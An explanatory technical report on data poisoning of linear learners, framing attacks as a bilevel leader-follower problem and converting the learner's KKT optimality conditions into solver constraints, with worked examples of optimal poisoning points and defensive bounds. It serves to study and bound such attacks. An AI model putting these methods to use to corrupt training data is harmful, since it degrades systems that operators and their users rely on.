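# Data poisoning as a leader-follower optimisation problem and its KKT reformulation

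## What is data poisoning, and what mathematics does the problem need?

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone adds or alters a machine-learning system's training examples so that training produces a model that suits the attacker. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, defines it by the attacker's control of a subset of the training data. In this report, a *poisoning point* is a training example that the attacker adds or alters before training. The *clean data* are the examples that the attacker has not touched. The *budget* is the limit on how many points the attacker may add or alter, or on how much the attacker may alter them.

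Attackers can poison many datasets because those datasets accept data from strangers. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes a passive route, in which outsiders leave corrupted data on the web for a crawler to collect, and an active one, in which they send samples directly to a chatbot, a spam filter or a database of user profiles. An early attack targeted SpamBayes, a filter that scores an email by its words. The attacker sends junk mail padded with words from ordinary correspondence. Once that mail is in the training set with the label "spam", the filter gives ordinary correspondence a higher spam score too, and people start losing real mail. That attack dates from 2008. Vassilev and colleagues date the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against a program that generated signatures for computer worms. Research has since spread to deep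 learning, online learning and large language models, according to *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026).

Poisoning differs from *evasion*, in which the attacker leaves training alone and changes an input to the finished model. A spammer who rewords a message to get it past a filter is practising evasion, and the filter treats everyone else's mail as before. Poisoning changes the filter itself, so emails nobody has tampered with can get a different verdict. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes poisoning from attacks that tamper directly with a model's parameters. Backdoor attacks combine poisoned training data with a trigger that the attacker later places in the input.

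Poisoners usually have one of three aims. The first is to make the model less accurate overall, as in the attack on SpamBayes. The second is to produce a particular model. In *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners* (Mei and Zhu, 2015), the attacker chooses a set of weights in advance, for example those of a spam filter that ignores the word "credit", and pulls the learned weights towards them. The third is to change one prediction, such as how a speech recogniser classifies a particular person's recording of a particular digit. Routine accuracy checks tend to reveal general damage, but an attack on a single prediction is harder to detect because it hardly changes the average, as *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) points out.

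Whatever the aim, a poisoner planning an attack needs to know what model training will produce from each dataset they might create. An evader doesn't have this difficulty because the model they attack is already fixed. For some learners, optimisation theory gives an exact description of the trained model.

### Training as minimisation

Supervised training starts from labelled examples $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_n, y_n)$. Each $x_i$ is a list of numbers, the *features* (how often certain words occur in an email, say), and $y_i$ is the correct answer. A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight, sums the results and may add a constant $b$, the *bias*, which gives the score $w^\top x + b$. Training picks the weights and bias that make the following quantity as small as possible:

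$$\text{total loss on the training examples} \;+\; \text{regularisation term}.$$

The *loss* measures how badly the model fits an example. The *regularisation term* penalises large weights, which keeps the model from changing too much to fit a few examples. The three learners most important to this subject differ mainly in their loss.

**Ridge regression** predicts a number and squares the errors. With the examples stacked as the rows of a matrix $X$ and the answers in a vector $y$, scikit-learn's *Linear Models*, the manual of a widely used software library, gives the problem as

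$$\min_{w}\; \|Xw - y\|_2^2 + \alpha \|w\|_2^2 ,$$

where $\alpha \ge 0$ sets the strength of the penalty. At $\alpha = 0$ this is ordinary least squares.

With a single feature and no bias, calculus gives the slope directly as $w = \sum x_i y_i / (\sum x_i^2 + \alpha)$. Suppose the clean data are the points $(1, 1)$ and $(2, 2)$ and $\alpha = 1$. Then $w = 5/6$, a little under the true slope of 1. If the attacker adds one poisoning point, $(3, -3)$, the numerator drops to $-4$ and the denominator rises to 15, so the slope becomes about $-0.27$ and the trend is reversed. With $\alpha = 10$, the same point moves the slope from 0.33 to $-0.17$, a change of 0.5 instead of 1.1. The heavier penalty reduces the effect of the attack, but it makes the fit to the clean data poor even without the poisoning point.

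**Logistic regression** sorts examples into two classes, with labels $y_i = +1$ and $y_i = -1$. The relevant number is the *margin* $y_i(w^\top x_i + b)$, which is positive when the score has the correct sign and grows with the model's confidence. In the form that Mei and Zhu use, with $\alpha$ again for the strength of the penalty, the problem is

$$\min_{w,b}\; \sum_{i=1}^n \log\!\left(1 + e^{-y_i(w^\top x_i + b)}\right) + \frac{\alpha}{2}\|w\|_2^2 .$$

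The loss is about 0.13 for an example with margin 2 and about 2.13 for one with margin $-2$. It is never zero, so every example influences the fitted model at least slightly.

**The support vector machine** (SVM) also separates two classes, and it looks for a boundary that leaves the examples on the correct side with room to spare; Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, describe it as a search for "large margin" separators. Its *hinge loss* is $\max\{0,\, 1 - y_i(w^\top x_i + b)\}$, which is exactly zero once the margin reaches 1. The hinge has a kink at that point, where no gradient exists. The usual remedy gives each example its own variable $\xi_i$, a *slack*, and moves the kink into constraints:

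$$\min_{w,b,\xi}\; \frac{1}{2}\|w\|_2^2 + C\sum_{i=1}^n \xi_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i(w^\top x_i + b) \ge 1 - \xi_i,\;\; \xi_i \ge 0 .$$

At the optimum each slack equals the hinge loss of its example. The constant $C$ multiplies the loss instead of the penalty, so a large $C$ means weak regularisation. The hinge loss is flat for margins above 1, so an attacker cannot alter the trained SVM by making a small change to an example whose margin is comfortably above 1.

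### Convexity and the single minimiser

A point is *feasible* if it satisfies all the constraints. A *global optimum* of a minimisation problem is a feasible point that no other feasible point beats, and a *local optimum* is one that no nearby feasible point beats. The function $w^4 - 4w^2 + w$ has a global optimum at $w \approx -1.47$, where its value is about $-5.4$, and a local optimum that is not global at $w \approx 1.35$, where its value is about $-2.6$. A method that starts at $w = 2$ and only moves downhill in small steps will stop at the local optimum, because the function's values near that point don't show that a lower minimum exists elsewhere.

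Convex functions rule this out. A function is *convex* if the straight line between any two points of its graph never runs below the graph; a bowl is the standard picture. *Strong convexity* asks for a minimum amount of curvature on top of that. One inequality covers both. For all points $u$ and $v$ and every $t$ between 0 and 1,

$$f\big((1-t)u + tv\big) \;\le\; (1-t)f(u) + t f(v) - \frac{m}{2}\,t(1-t)\,\|u - v\|_2^2 .$$

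With $m = 0$ this is the definition of convexity, and with some $m > 0$ it is the definition of strong convexity.

Chen (2025), in *Minima of Convex Functions; Algorithmic Setup*, lecture notes from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, gives the short proof that every local minimum of a convex function is global. Suppose some point $v$ had a lower value than a local minimum $u$. By convexity every point on the segment from $u$ to $v$, apart from $u$ itself, would have a lower value than $u$. Some of those points lie as close to $u$ as one likes, so $u$ was not a local minimum after all. (The feasible set has to be convex too, or the segment might leave it.)

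A convex function can have more than one minimiser. An example in the scikit-learn manual fits ordinary least squares to three points whose two features are identical, $(0,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(2,2)$, with answers 0, 1 and 2. The software reports the weights 0.5 and 0.5, but 1 and 0 also fit the points perfectly, as do 7 and $-6$ and any other pair that sums to 1. On a new input $(3, 0)$, the three models listed here predict 1.5, 3 and 21, so an attacker who knew only that training finds *a* minimiser would know very little about the prediction.

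A strongly convex function has no flat bottom and exactly one minimiser. If two different points $u$ and $v$ both attained the lowest value, the inequality with $t = 1/2$ would make the value at their midpoint lower by at least $\frac{m}{8}\|u - v\|_2^2$, which is impossible. So there is at most one minimiser. There is at least one because a strongly convex function eventually rises like a quadratic in every direction.

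The regularisation term matters for poisoning because it makes the solution to the training problem unique. Adding $\frac{m}{2}\|w\|_2^2$ to a convex function makes it strongly convex, and the squared, logistic and hinge losses are all convex. In the example with identical features, any $\alpha > 0$ leaves exactly one solution, which must give the two features equal weights because swapping them doesn't change the problem.

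Neither the logistic regression nor the SVM above penalises the bias $b$, so the argument shows that the optimal weights are unique, but not necessarily that the bias is. Logistic regression still has a single optimum as long as both classes occur in the data, but the SVM may have several. With two examples, $x = -1$ labelled $-1$ and $x = 1$ labelled $+1$, and $C = 1/4$, the optimal weight is $1/2$, but every bias between $-1/2$ and $1/2$ gives the same objective value, because shifting the bias within this range lowers the loss on one example by as much as it raises the loss on the other. At the input $x = 0$ the score is just $b$, so the trained SVM could classify that input either way.

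### The KKT conditions

Without constraints, the gradient of a smooth function is zero at a minimiser. With constraints, the gradient may be nonzero at the best feasible point, because that point can lie on a boundary beyond which the function keeps decreasing. The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions extend the zero-gradient condition to constrained problems. Kuhn and Tucker published them in 1951, and it later emerged that Karush had stated them in an unpublished master's thesis in 1939.

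Consider the problem of minimising $f(w)$ subject to inequalities $g_j(w) \le 0$ and equalities $h_i(w) = 0$. Each constraint receives a number, its *multiplier*: $\lambda_j$ for an inequality and $\mu_i$ for an equality. In the form that Farina (2025), in *Lagrange multipliers and KKT conditions*, lecture notes from MIT, sets out, the conditions are these:

- *Stationarity*: $\nabla f(w) + \sum_j \lambda_j \nabla g_j(w) + \sum_i \mu_i \nabla h_i(w) = 0$. Any remaining slope of the objective is exactly offset by the constraints.
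- *Primal feasibility*: $g_j(w) \le 0$ and $h_i(w) = 0$. The point satisfies the constraints.
- *Dual feasibility*: $\lambda_j \ge 0$. An inequality can push in one direction only.
- *Complementarity*: $\lambda_j\, g_j(w) = 0$ for every $j$. Either the constraint is tight or its multiplier is zero.

As an example of the KKT conditions, suppose we want to minimise $(w - 2)^2$ subject to $w \le 1$, so that $g(w) = w - 1$. Stationarity requires $2(w - 2) + \lambda = 0$, and complementarity requires $\lambda(w - 1) = 0$, so either $\lambda = 0$ or $w = 1$. If $\lambda = 0$, stationarity gives $w = 2$, which violates the constraint. If $w = 1$, stationarity gives $\lambda = 2$, which is non-negative as required. The solution is therefore $w = 1$ with multiplier $\lambda = 2$.

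The multiplier also measures how quickly the lowest attainable value falls as the constraint is relaxed. Raising the limit from 1 to 1.1 lowers that value from 1 to 0.81, a drop about twice as large as the increase in the limit. If the limit were 3, the constraint would have no effect, so the optimum would be $w = 2$ and the multiplier would be zero.

The KKT conditions nearly always hold at an optimum. One exception is the problem of minimising $w$ subject to $w^2 \le 0$. Only $w = 0$ is feasible, so it is the optimum, but the constraint's gradient is zero there and stationarity would require $1 + \lambda \cdot 0 = 0$, which is impossible. Mathematicians exclude such cases by assuming a *constraint qualification*. If all the constraints are linear, none is needed and every local optimum satisfies the KKT conditions. If the inequalities are convex and the equalities linear, *Slater's condition*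 is enough. It requires a feasible point that satisfies every inequality strictly, with $<$ in place of $\le$. The example violates it because no real $w$ satisfies $w^2 < 0$.

The converse, that a point satisfying the conditions is an optimum, is false in general. The function with two valleys has no constraints, so the KKT conditions ask only for a zero gradient, and they hold in the deep valley, in the shallow one and on top of the hill in between. They do become sufficient when $f$ and the $g_j$ are convex and the $h_i$ linear. Farina proves it in a few lines. Let $w^*$ satisfy the conditions and define

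$$L(w) = f(w) + \sum_j \lambda_j g_j(w) + \sum_i \mu_i h_i(w).$$

This function is convex because the $\lambda_j$ are non-negative, and its gradient is zero at $w^*$ by stationarity, so $w^*$ minimises $L$. At any feasible $w$ the added terms are zero or negative, so $f(w) \ge L(w) \ge L(w^*)$. The added terms are zero at $w^*$ by complementarity, so $L(w^*) = f(w^*)$. Therefore $f(w) \ge f(w^*)$ for every feasible $w$.

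For all three learners, a list of equations and inequalities identifies the trained model precisely. Ridge regression and logistic regression have convex objectives and no constraints, so a model is optimal exactly when the gradient of its training objective is zero. The SVM in its slack form has a convex objective and linear constraints, so the KKT conditions are necessary and sufficient, with no constraint qualification to check. We can therefore test whether a candidate model is optimal without running the training algorithm.

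## How is the attack written as a leader-follower problem?

If a dataset determines the trained model, an attacker can compare sets of poisoning points by the models they would produce. Economists have studied decisions of this kind since 1934, when Heinrich von Stackelberg described markets in which one firm, the *leader*, commits first and another, the *follower*, then makes the choice that suits it best. In data poisoning, the attacker is the leader and the learner is the follower. Such a situation can be written as a *bilevel problem*, which is an optimisation problem in which some of the variables must be a solution to a second optimisation problem. Kleinert, Labbé and colleagues, in *A Survey on Mixed-Integer Programming Techniques in Bilevel Optimization*, trace the first use of bilevel problems to a 1973 paper on the cheapest mix of weapons for a military purpose.

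### The formula

Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, write the problem out for logistic regression. The clean data are $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_n, y_n)$, and the attacker adds $q$ poisoning points $(x^p_k, y^p_k)$. If $\ell(w; x, y)$ stands for the loss of a model with weights $w$ on one example, the attack is

$$\max_{x^p_1, \dots, x^p_q}\;\; \sum_{i=1}^n \ell(\hat w; x_i, y_i)$$

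$$\text{subject to}\quad x^p_k \in [0,1]^d \;\text{ for } k = 1, \dots, q,$$

$$\hat w = \arg\min_{w}\; \Big\{ \sum_{i=1}^n \ell(w; x_i, y_i) + \sum_{k=1}^q \ell(w; x^p_k, y^p_k) + \alpha \|w\|_2^2 \Big\}.$$

The last line is the *lower-level problem*, which belongs to the learner. The rest is the *upper-level problem*, which belongs to the attacker.

The attacker's variables are the features of the poisoning points. Costa and colleagues fix the labels in advance and treat the number of points, $q$, as the budget. They rescale every feature to lie between 0 and 1, and the poisoning points must stay in that range. One feature equals 1 for every example, so its weight serves as the bias. The penalty therefore covers the bias too, which makes the lower-level problem strongly convex in all its variables and gives it exactly one solution.

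The feasible set can include other restrictions. For example, a model of house prices may use the neighbourhood, which software usually encodes as a row of zeros with a single 1. *Generating Poisoning Attacks Against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features* (Guedes-Ayala, Schewe and colleagues, 2025) requires every poisoning point to have exactly one 1 in each such row. Without that rule, the optimal attack might involve a house that is 40% in one neighbourhood and 60% in another. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) lets the attacker add points but not alter existing ones, because anyone can submit a product review, but changing other people's reviews would require breaking into the system.

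The attacker's objective counts the loss only on the clean data, which represents the ordinary inputs the model will receive in use, where the attacker wants it to fail. A large loss on the poisoning points themselves would not help the attacker. The objective also omits the penalty because that term is part of how the learner trains and does not measure whether the attack succeeds.

The weights $\hat w$ appear in the attacker's objective, but the attacker can't choose them. Otherwise, the attacker could make the loss as high as they liked by picking absurd weights, without adding any poisoning points. The last line of the formula allows only the weights that training would produce from the combined data. *A Review of Bilevel Optimization* (2025) calls a pair of leader's decision and follower's response feasible only if the response is optimal for that decision. Standard solvers don't accept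 "is a minimiser of" as a constraint, so the KKT conditions will replace it.

The ridge regression example from the previous section shows why the attacker has to anticipate the response. The clean data were $(1,1)$ and $(2,2)$, with $\alpha = 1$. Suppose the attacker may add one point with the answer $-3$ and any feature value $x$ between 0 and 10. Training then gives the slope

$$\hat w(x) = \frac{5 - 3x}{6 + x^2},$$

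and the clean loss is $5(\hat w(x) - 1)^2$. One might expect the most extreme point to do the most harm. But $x = 10$ gives a slope of $-0.24$ and a clean loss of 7.6, while $x \approx 4.63$ gives a slope of $-0.32$ and a clean loss of 8.8, which is the maximum. A point further out pulls harder on the line, but a line through the origin needs only a gentle downward slope to reach it.

### Damage, target models and single predictions

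The formula above describes an attacker who wants to cause general damage. For the other aims, the lower-level problem stays the same and the upper-level objective changes.

Mei and Zhu wrote the objective in a form that covers many aims at once. Let $D_0$ be the original training set, $D$ the set after the attack, and $\hat w_D$ the model that training produces from $D$. The attacker solves

$$\min_{D \in \mathcal{D}}\;\; R_A(\hat w_D) + E_A(D, D_0).$$

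The *attacker risk* $R_A$ measures how far the trained model is from what the attacker wants. The *attacker effort* $E_A$ measures how much the attacker has changed the data, on the assumption that small changes are harder to detect. The set $\mathcal{D}$ contains the feasible manipulations, so any hard limit, such as a maximum number of altered examples, is part of its definition.

For an attacker with a target model $w^*$, Mei and Zhu use

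$$R_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\|\hat w_D - w^*\|_2^2, \qquad E_A = \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|X - X_0\|_F^2 ,$$

where the second norm is the sum of the squared changes to all the features, and $\gamma$ sets how much risk the attacker will accept to save effort. For the spam filter that was to ignore the word "credit", deleting the word from the record of every email achieves the aim with an effort of 390. Their optimised attack achieved it with 232, by lowering the word's frequency in spam and raising it in legitimate mail until the word no longer helped to tell them apart.

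The choice of effort function can matter as much as the target. Mei and Zhu took records of how many days Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen in each of the 101 years from 1900 to 2000. The least-squares trend is a decline of 0.1 days a year, and their imaginary attacker wants to hide this sign of warming by altering the yearly figures. If effort is the sum of the squared changes, the best attack tilts the whole series slightly, moving no year by more than about 5 days. If effort is the sum of the absolute changes, the best attack alters only the last year, raising it by about 170 days. This is because the slope is a weighted sum of the yearly figures, with the largest weights at the two ends of the series, and every day of change adds the same amount of effort wherever it is made. Both attacks produce a flat line, but an analyst looking at the data would almost certainly notice the second.

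An attacker who wants to change one prediction needs only one example in the objective. Goldblum and colleagues write the problem as

$$\min_{X^p \in \mathcal{C}}\;\; \ell(\hat w; x^t, y^{\text{adv}}),$$

where $x^t$ is the input whose classification the attacker wants to change, $y^{\text{adv}}$ is the label the attacker wants it to receive, and $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of permitted poisoning points, for instance images that differ only slightly from clean ones. The clean data have disappeared from the upper level and survive only in the training problem. Nothing in this objective protects the model's accuracy on other inputs, so an attacker who cares about stealth has to rely on a tight budget or add a term for it.

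The attacker can also fix the result and minimise the changes. In *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018), the attacker looks for the smallest change to the training set that will make the learner produce a model with a stated property, such as giving a certain input a certain label. Solving this problem tells us how much poisoning an outcome requires, rather than what a given amount of poisoning can achieve, as in the version with a budget.

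### Machine teaching

Mei and Zhu's model comes from *machine teaching*, the study of how to design a training set so that a learner reaches a model that a teacher has already chosen. For example, a geologist who knows how to classify rocks might pick the most instructive samples for students. Zhu (2013), in *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family*, had already noted that the teacher could be an adversary who supplies "poisonous training examples". The attacker has the same mathematical role as the teacher, but a harmful goal.

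Zhu and colleagues give an example of how a teacher can reduce the number of examples a learner needs. A learner has to find a threshold between 0 and 1, below which the label is negative and above which it is positive. It needs on the order of 1,000 random examples to locate the threshold to within 0.001. If it can choose which points to ask about, it needs around 10, because each answer halves the remaining interval. A teacher who knows the threshold needs only two examples, one just below it and one just above.

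A poisoner usually has a harder task than this teacher, because the training set also contains clean data, which pull the model towards the truth. The comparison still explains why the number of poisoning points alone is a poor guide to the harm they can do.

### What the learner and the attacker know

In von Stackelberg's markets, the follower sees what the leader has done and knows that it is responding to a rival. A machine learner, by contrast, minimises its training objective on the dataset it receives, whether or not anyone has tampered with it, so "responds optimally" means only that training reaches the minimum. The statistical case for training usually assumes that the data are a random sample from the population of interest, and Mei and Zhu point out that poisoned data may no longer be one.

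This lack of awareness makes the learner predictable. If the people who run the system suspected an attack, they might discard outliers before training, and the attacker would have to predict the result of a different procedure. Zhu and colleagues use the term *aware student* for a learner that expects its data to come from a teacher. Most work on machine teaching assumes an unaware student, as does the bilevel problem above.

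The attacker, by contrast, has to know a lot: the loss function, the strength of the penalty and the clean data. A small example from Zhu and colleagues shows what happens if one of these is wrong. A teacher wants a ridge regression with one feature and no bias to learn the slope 1, and believes that $\alpha = 1$. The point $(1,1)$ lies on the desired line, but the penalty would shrink the slope to $1/2$. The teacher therefore supplies $(1,2)$, which produces a slope of exactly 1. If the learner actually uses $\alpha = 2$, the same point produces a slope of $2/3$. (An aware learner that knew of the teacher's mistake could correct for it by training on $(1,3)$ instead.)

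Mei and Zhu acknowledge that full knowledge is a strong assumption and defend it as a starting point. Steinhardt and colleagues give a better reason for it, which is that security engineers consider it bad practice to rely on secrecy, and a determined attacker can often work out how a system operates. Overestimating the attacker is prudent when assessing how much damage a defence might let through. The assumption is much less convincing as a description of actual attackers, who often have only partial knowledge.

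### When several models are optimal

The formula assumes that training has a single best model, but for the two-example SVM in the previous section, every bias between $-1/2$ and $1/2$ was optimal. Suppose an attacker had produced that training set and wanted the input $x = 0$ to be labelled $+1$. The attack succeeds if the software returns a bias of 0.3 and fails if it returns $-0.3$. As Dempe (2023) explains in *Bilevel Transformations*, the leader cannot influence which optimal response the follower selects, so the leader's objective has no definite value.

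Let $S(D)$ be the set of all optimal models for the training set $D$, and let $F(w)$ be the attacker's gain from model $w$. The two usual ways to settle the matter are

$$\text{optimistic:}\;\; \max_{D}\, \max_{w \in S(D)} F(w), \qquad\qquad \text{pessimistic:}\;\; \max_{D}\, \min_{w \in S(D)} F(w).$$

In the *optimistic version* the learner breaks ties in the attacker's favour, and in the *pessimistic version* against the attacker. *A Survey on Bilevel Optimization Under Uncertainty* also mentions intermediate versions, for leaders who don't know how cooperative the follower will be.

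Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2024), in *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation*, describe Mei and Zhu's model as optimistic and find this reasonable because the learner has no hostile intent. That seems only half right, since such a learner has no reason to help the attacker either, and which of several optimal models it returns depends on details of the software. The better argument for the optimistic version is that it gives the most harm the attacker could hope to cause, which is what a defender needs to know.

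The pessimistic version also has the technical drawback that a best attack may not exist. Suppose a feature is zero throughout the clean data, so that least squares leaves its weight undetermined. The attacker can add a point on which this feature equals $t$, all other features are zero and the answer is $t$. The attacker wants to minimise the squared distance of the weight from 1 plus an effort of $t^2$. For any $t > 0$, least squares sets the weight to exactly 1, but at $t = 0$ the weight can be anything. An optimistic attacker chooses $t = 0$ and assumes the weight will be 1. A pessimistic attacker assumes the worst weight at $t = 0$ and so wants the smallest positive $t$, which does not exist.

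A ridge penalty of $\alpha = 0.1$ removes the difficulty. The weight is now $t^2/(t^2 + 0.1)$ for every $t$, including zero, and the best attack is $t \approx 0.41$, which gives a weight of about 0.63. More generally, a strongly convex training objective leaves one model in $S(D)$, so the maximum and minimum over $S(D)$ are equal and the two versions coincide. Guedes-Ayala and colleagues observe this for ridge regression, and it also holds for the logistic regression of Costa and colleagues.

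### Who moves first

Some of the best-known games between attackers and learners have the opposite order, with the learner leading. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) models evasion this way, rather than poisoning. An email provider trains and deploys a spam filter, and spammers experiment with it and then rewrite their messages. The provider therefore looks for the filter that will do best after the spammers have adapted.

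When the learner leads and the spammer follows, the pessimistic version is the natural one because the follower is an adversary. Brückner and Scheffer minimise the learner's objective under the worst of the spammer's optimal replies. They then assume that the spammer incurs a penalty proportional to the squared distance a message is moved in feature space. Together with a convex loss, this penalty gives the spammer a single best reply in feature space, just as the penalty on the weights gives the learner one in the poisoning problem. Benfield and colleagues drop the assumption and allow several best replies. Their classifier predicted later data more accurately than Brückner and Scheffer's on spam emails and fake reviews.

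In poisoning, the attacker moves first because the poisoning points have to be in the training set before training starts. Brückner and Scheffer object to models in which the adversary leads, because the adversary would have to disclose how the data will change before the learner commits to a model, and the learner could then train on the changed data. This is a good objection to such models of evasion, but it doesn't apply to poisoning. A poisoning attacker discloses nothing useful by moving first, because the learner sees the poisoning points without knowing which ones they are.

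In a third formulation, both sides choose at the same time, as in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012). This can suit a spammer who has no access to the filter, but not poisoning, because the learner's weights are by definition a response to the data.

However, the attacker leads only with respect to the weights. Before the attack, the defender who builds the system chooses the loss, the penalty and any data filtering, and an attacker with full knowledge responds to those choices. A complete model would have three stages: the defender picks a training procedure, the attacker picks the poisoning points, and training produces the weights. The bilevel problem covers the last two. One can compare defences by solving it for each training procedure under consideration.

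### When the problem becomes a min-max problem

If the game is *zero-sum*, meaning that one player's gain is always the other's loss, the attacker maximises the same objective that the learner minimises, and the bilevel problem reduces to a min-max problem. When several models are optimal for the learner, it doesn't matter which one the learner chooses, because they all give the attacker the same value.

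When the attacker wants general damage, poisoning is almost zero-sum, but not exactly, because the attacker maximises the loss on the clean data, while the learner also tries to fit the poisoning points and keep the weights small. This difference can change the attack. In the ridge regression example, if the attacker maximised the learner's entire training objective instead of the clean loss, the best choice would be $x = 5/3$, which cancels the trend in the clean data and makes the slope zero. The training objective is then 14, and no attack can push it higher, because the learner can always get 14 by setting the slope to zero. But 9 of that is loss on the poisoning point, so the clean loss is only 5, compared with 8.8 when the attacker maximises it directly.

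Steinhardt and colleagues use a min-max problem anyway, as a way to bound the damage. Their defender discards every point outside a feasible set $\mathcal{F}$, for instance points too far from the centre of their class, and trains on what remains. The attacker adds $\epsilon n$ points to $n$ clean ones. The defender's training problem has a cap on the size of the weights in place of a penalty, so its objective consists of losses alone. Three steps lead from the loss on new data, which is what they ultimately care about, to a min-max problem:

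- They replace the loss on new data with the average loss on the clean training data. This is an approximation, and it fails if the model overfits.
- They add the loss on the poisoning points. Losses are never negative, so this can only raise the total and the result is still an upper bound. It is a tight one if the model fits the poisoning points well.
- They let the defender train on all the clean data, including the clean points that the filter would have discarded. This is again an approximation, and it is reasonable if the filter isn't too aggressive.

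Attacker and learner now have the same objective, and the quantity to compute is

$$M = \max_{D_p \subseteq \mathcal{F}}\; \min_{w}\; \frac{1}{n}\Big[\sum_{(x,y) \in D_c} \ell(w; x, y) + \sum_{(x,y) \in D_p} \ell(w; x, y)\Big],$$

where $D_c$ is the clean data and $D_p$ the set of poisoning points.

The order of moves matters here as well. If the attacker could see the weights before choosing the points, the attacker would do at least as well, so swapping the maximum and the minimum gives a number no smaller than $M$. The swapped problem is much easier. Against fixed weights, the worst attack places all $\epsilon n$ points at the single location where the loss is greatest, which leaves

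$$M \;\le\; \min_{w}\; \Big[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,y) \in D_c} \ell(w; x, y) + \epsilon \max_{(x,y) \in \mathcal{F}} \ell(w; x, y)\Big].$$

For a convex loss, the expression in brackets is convex in $w$, so the learner's side of the problem has no misleading local optima.

The effect of the simplification depends on the data. Steinhardt and colleagues trained SVMs to distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s and photographs of dogs from photographs of fish, with a filter that used the true centre of each class. Except at small budgets, the SVMs fitted the poisoning points almost perfectly, so the second step added little and the clean loss under their attack came close to the bound. On spam emails and film reviews, the best attack they found fell far short of the bound, partly because the bound allowed fractional word counts, which real text cannot have.

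The shortcut also works only for attackers who want general damage. An attacker with a target model or a target prediction may not care whether the overall loss rises or falls. Brückner and Scheffer make the same point about fraudsters, who want money rather than a high error rate. The problem still has two levels for these attackers and for anyone who wants the exact clean loss, as Costa and colleagues do.

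## How do the learner's optimality conditions become constraints?

For a convex training problem, the KKT conditions identify the trained model by equations and inequalities alone, which a standard solver accepts as constraints. Mei and Zhu therefore put them in place of the learner's minimisation. Let $O_A(D, w)$ be the attacker's objective and $O_L(D, w)$ the training objective, and let $g_j$ and $h_i$ be the constraints of the training problem, if it has any. The attack is then

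$$\min_{D \in \mathcal{D},\; w,\; \lambda,\; \mu}\; O_A(D, w)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \nabla_w O_L(D,w) + \sum_j \lambda_j \nabla_w g_j(D,w) + \sum_i \mu_i \nabla_w h_i(D,w) = 0,$$

$$\lambda_j\, g_j(D,w) = 0,\quad g_j(D,w) \le 0,\quad h_i(D,w) = 0,\quad \lambda_j \ge 0 .$$

This is the *single-level reformulation*. The minimisation is now over the weights and multipliers as well as the data. The attacker still can't choose the weights and multipliers freely, because for any given dataset only an optimal model satisfies the constraints. A solver can therefore adjust the data and the weights together.

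### A two-point example

Suppose the clean data consist of the single point $(1, 1)$. The attacker adds one poisoning point $(z, 1)$, with $z$ between $-1$ and 1, and the learner fits $y = wx$ by least squares without a penalty. Training minimises

$$(w - 1)^2 + (zw - 1)^2 .$$

The derivative with respect to $w$ is $2(w-1) + 2z(zw-1)$. Setting it to zero and collecting terms gives the stationarity equation

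$$(1 + z^2)\, w = 1 + z .$$

The second derivative, $2(1+z^2)$, is at least 2 for every $z$ the attacker chooses, so the training objective is strongly convex even without a penalty, and each $z$ gives exactly one $w$. For example, $z = 1/2$ gives $w = 1.2$. The pair $z = 1/2$, $w = 5$ would do far more damage, but it violates the equation because training on the two training points does not give a slope of 5.

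An attacker who wants to maximise the clean loss now faces the problem

$$\max_{z,\,w}\; (w-1)^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad (1+z^2)\,w = 1+z,\quad -1 \le z \le 1 .$$

This is an ordinary optimisation problem with two unknowns, but it isn't convex. The pairs $(z, w) = (0, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$ both satisfy the equation, but their midpoint $(1/2, 1)$ doesn't, since the left side is 1.25 there and the right side is 1.5. A non-convex problem may have local maxima that are not global, and this one does.

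The difficult term is $z^2 w$, which is *trilinear* because it is a product of three decision variables, $z \cdot z \cdot w$. A product of two is *bilinear*. In this example, one could eliminate $w$ by dividing by $1 + z^2$, which leaves a function of $z$ alone. This is unattractive with many features because the formula for the weights then contains the inverse of a matrix built from the training examples, and the inverse's entries are ratios of long polynomials in the attacker's variables. Keeping the weights as unknowns adds a few variables, but the equations stay short.

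### Ridge regression

Ridge regression has no constraints and therefore no multipliers, so the KKT conditions reduce to a zero gradient. With $q$ poisoning points $(x^p_k, y^p_k)$ this gives one equation for each feature $j$:

$$\sum_{i=1}^n (w^\top x_i - y_i)\, x_{ij} \;+\; \sum_{k=1}^q (w^\top x^p_k - y^p_k)\, x^p_{kj} \;+\; \alpha w_j = 0 .$$

The first sum is easy to handle because the clean examples are known numbers, which makes it linear in the weights. It stays a single short expression even with a million clean examples.

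The second sum mixes the attacker's variables with the learner's. The prediction $w^\top x^p_k$ multiplies each weight by a poisoned feature, so it is bilinear. Differentiating the squared error multiplies the prediction by the feature $x^p_{kj}$, which gives trilinear terms $x^p_{kj}\, x^p_{kl}\, w_l$.

A modeller can reduce the trilinear terms to bilinear ones by giving the prediction on each poisoning point its own variable, $u_k = w^\top x^p_k$. The stationarity equation then contains $u_k x^p_{kj}$, and the definition of $u_k$ contains $w_l x^p_{kl}$. For $d$ features and $q$ poisoning points, this replaces $d^2 q$ trilinear terms with $2dq$ bilinear ones. With 20 features and 10 poisoning points, that is 400 products instead of 4,000. The problem is still just as non-convex, but many global solvers are designed to handle products of two variables.

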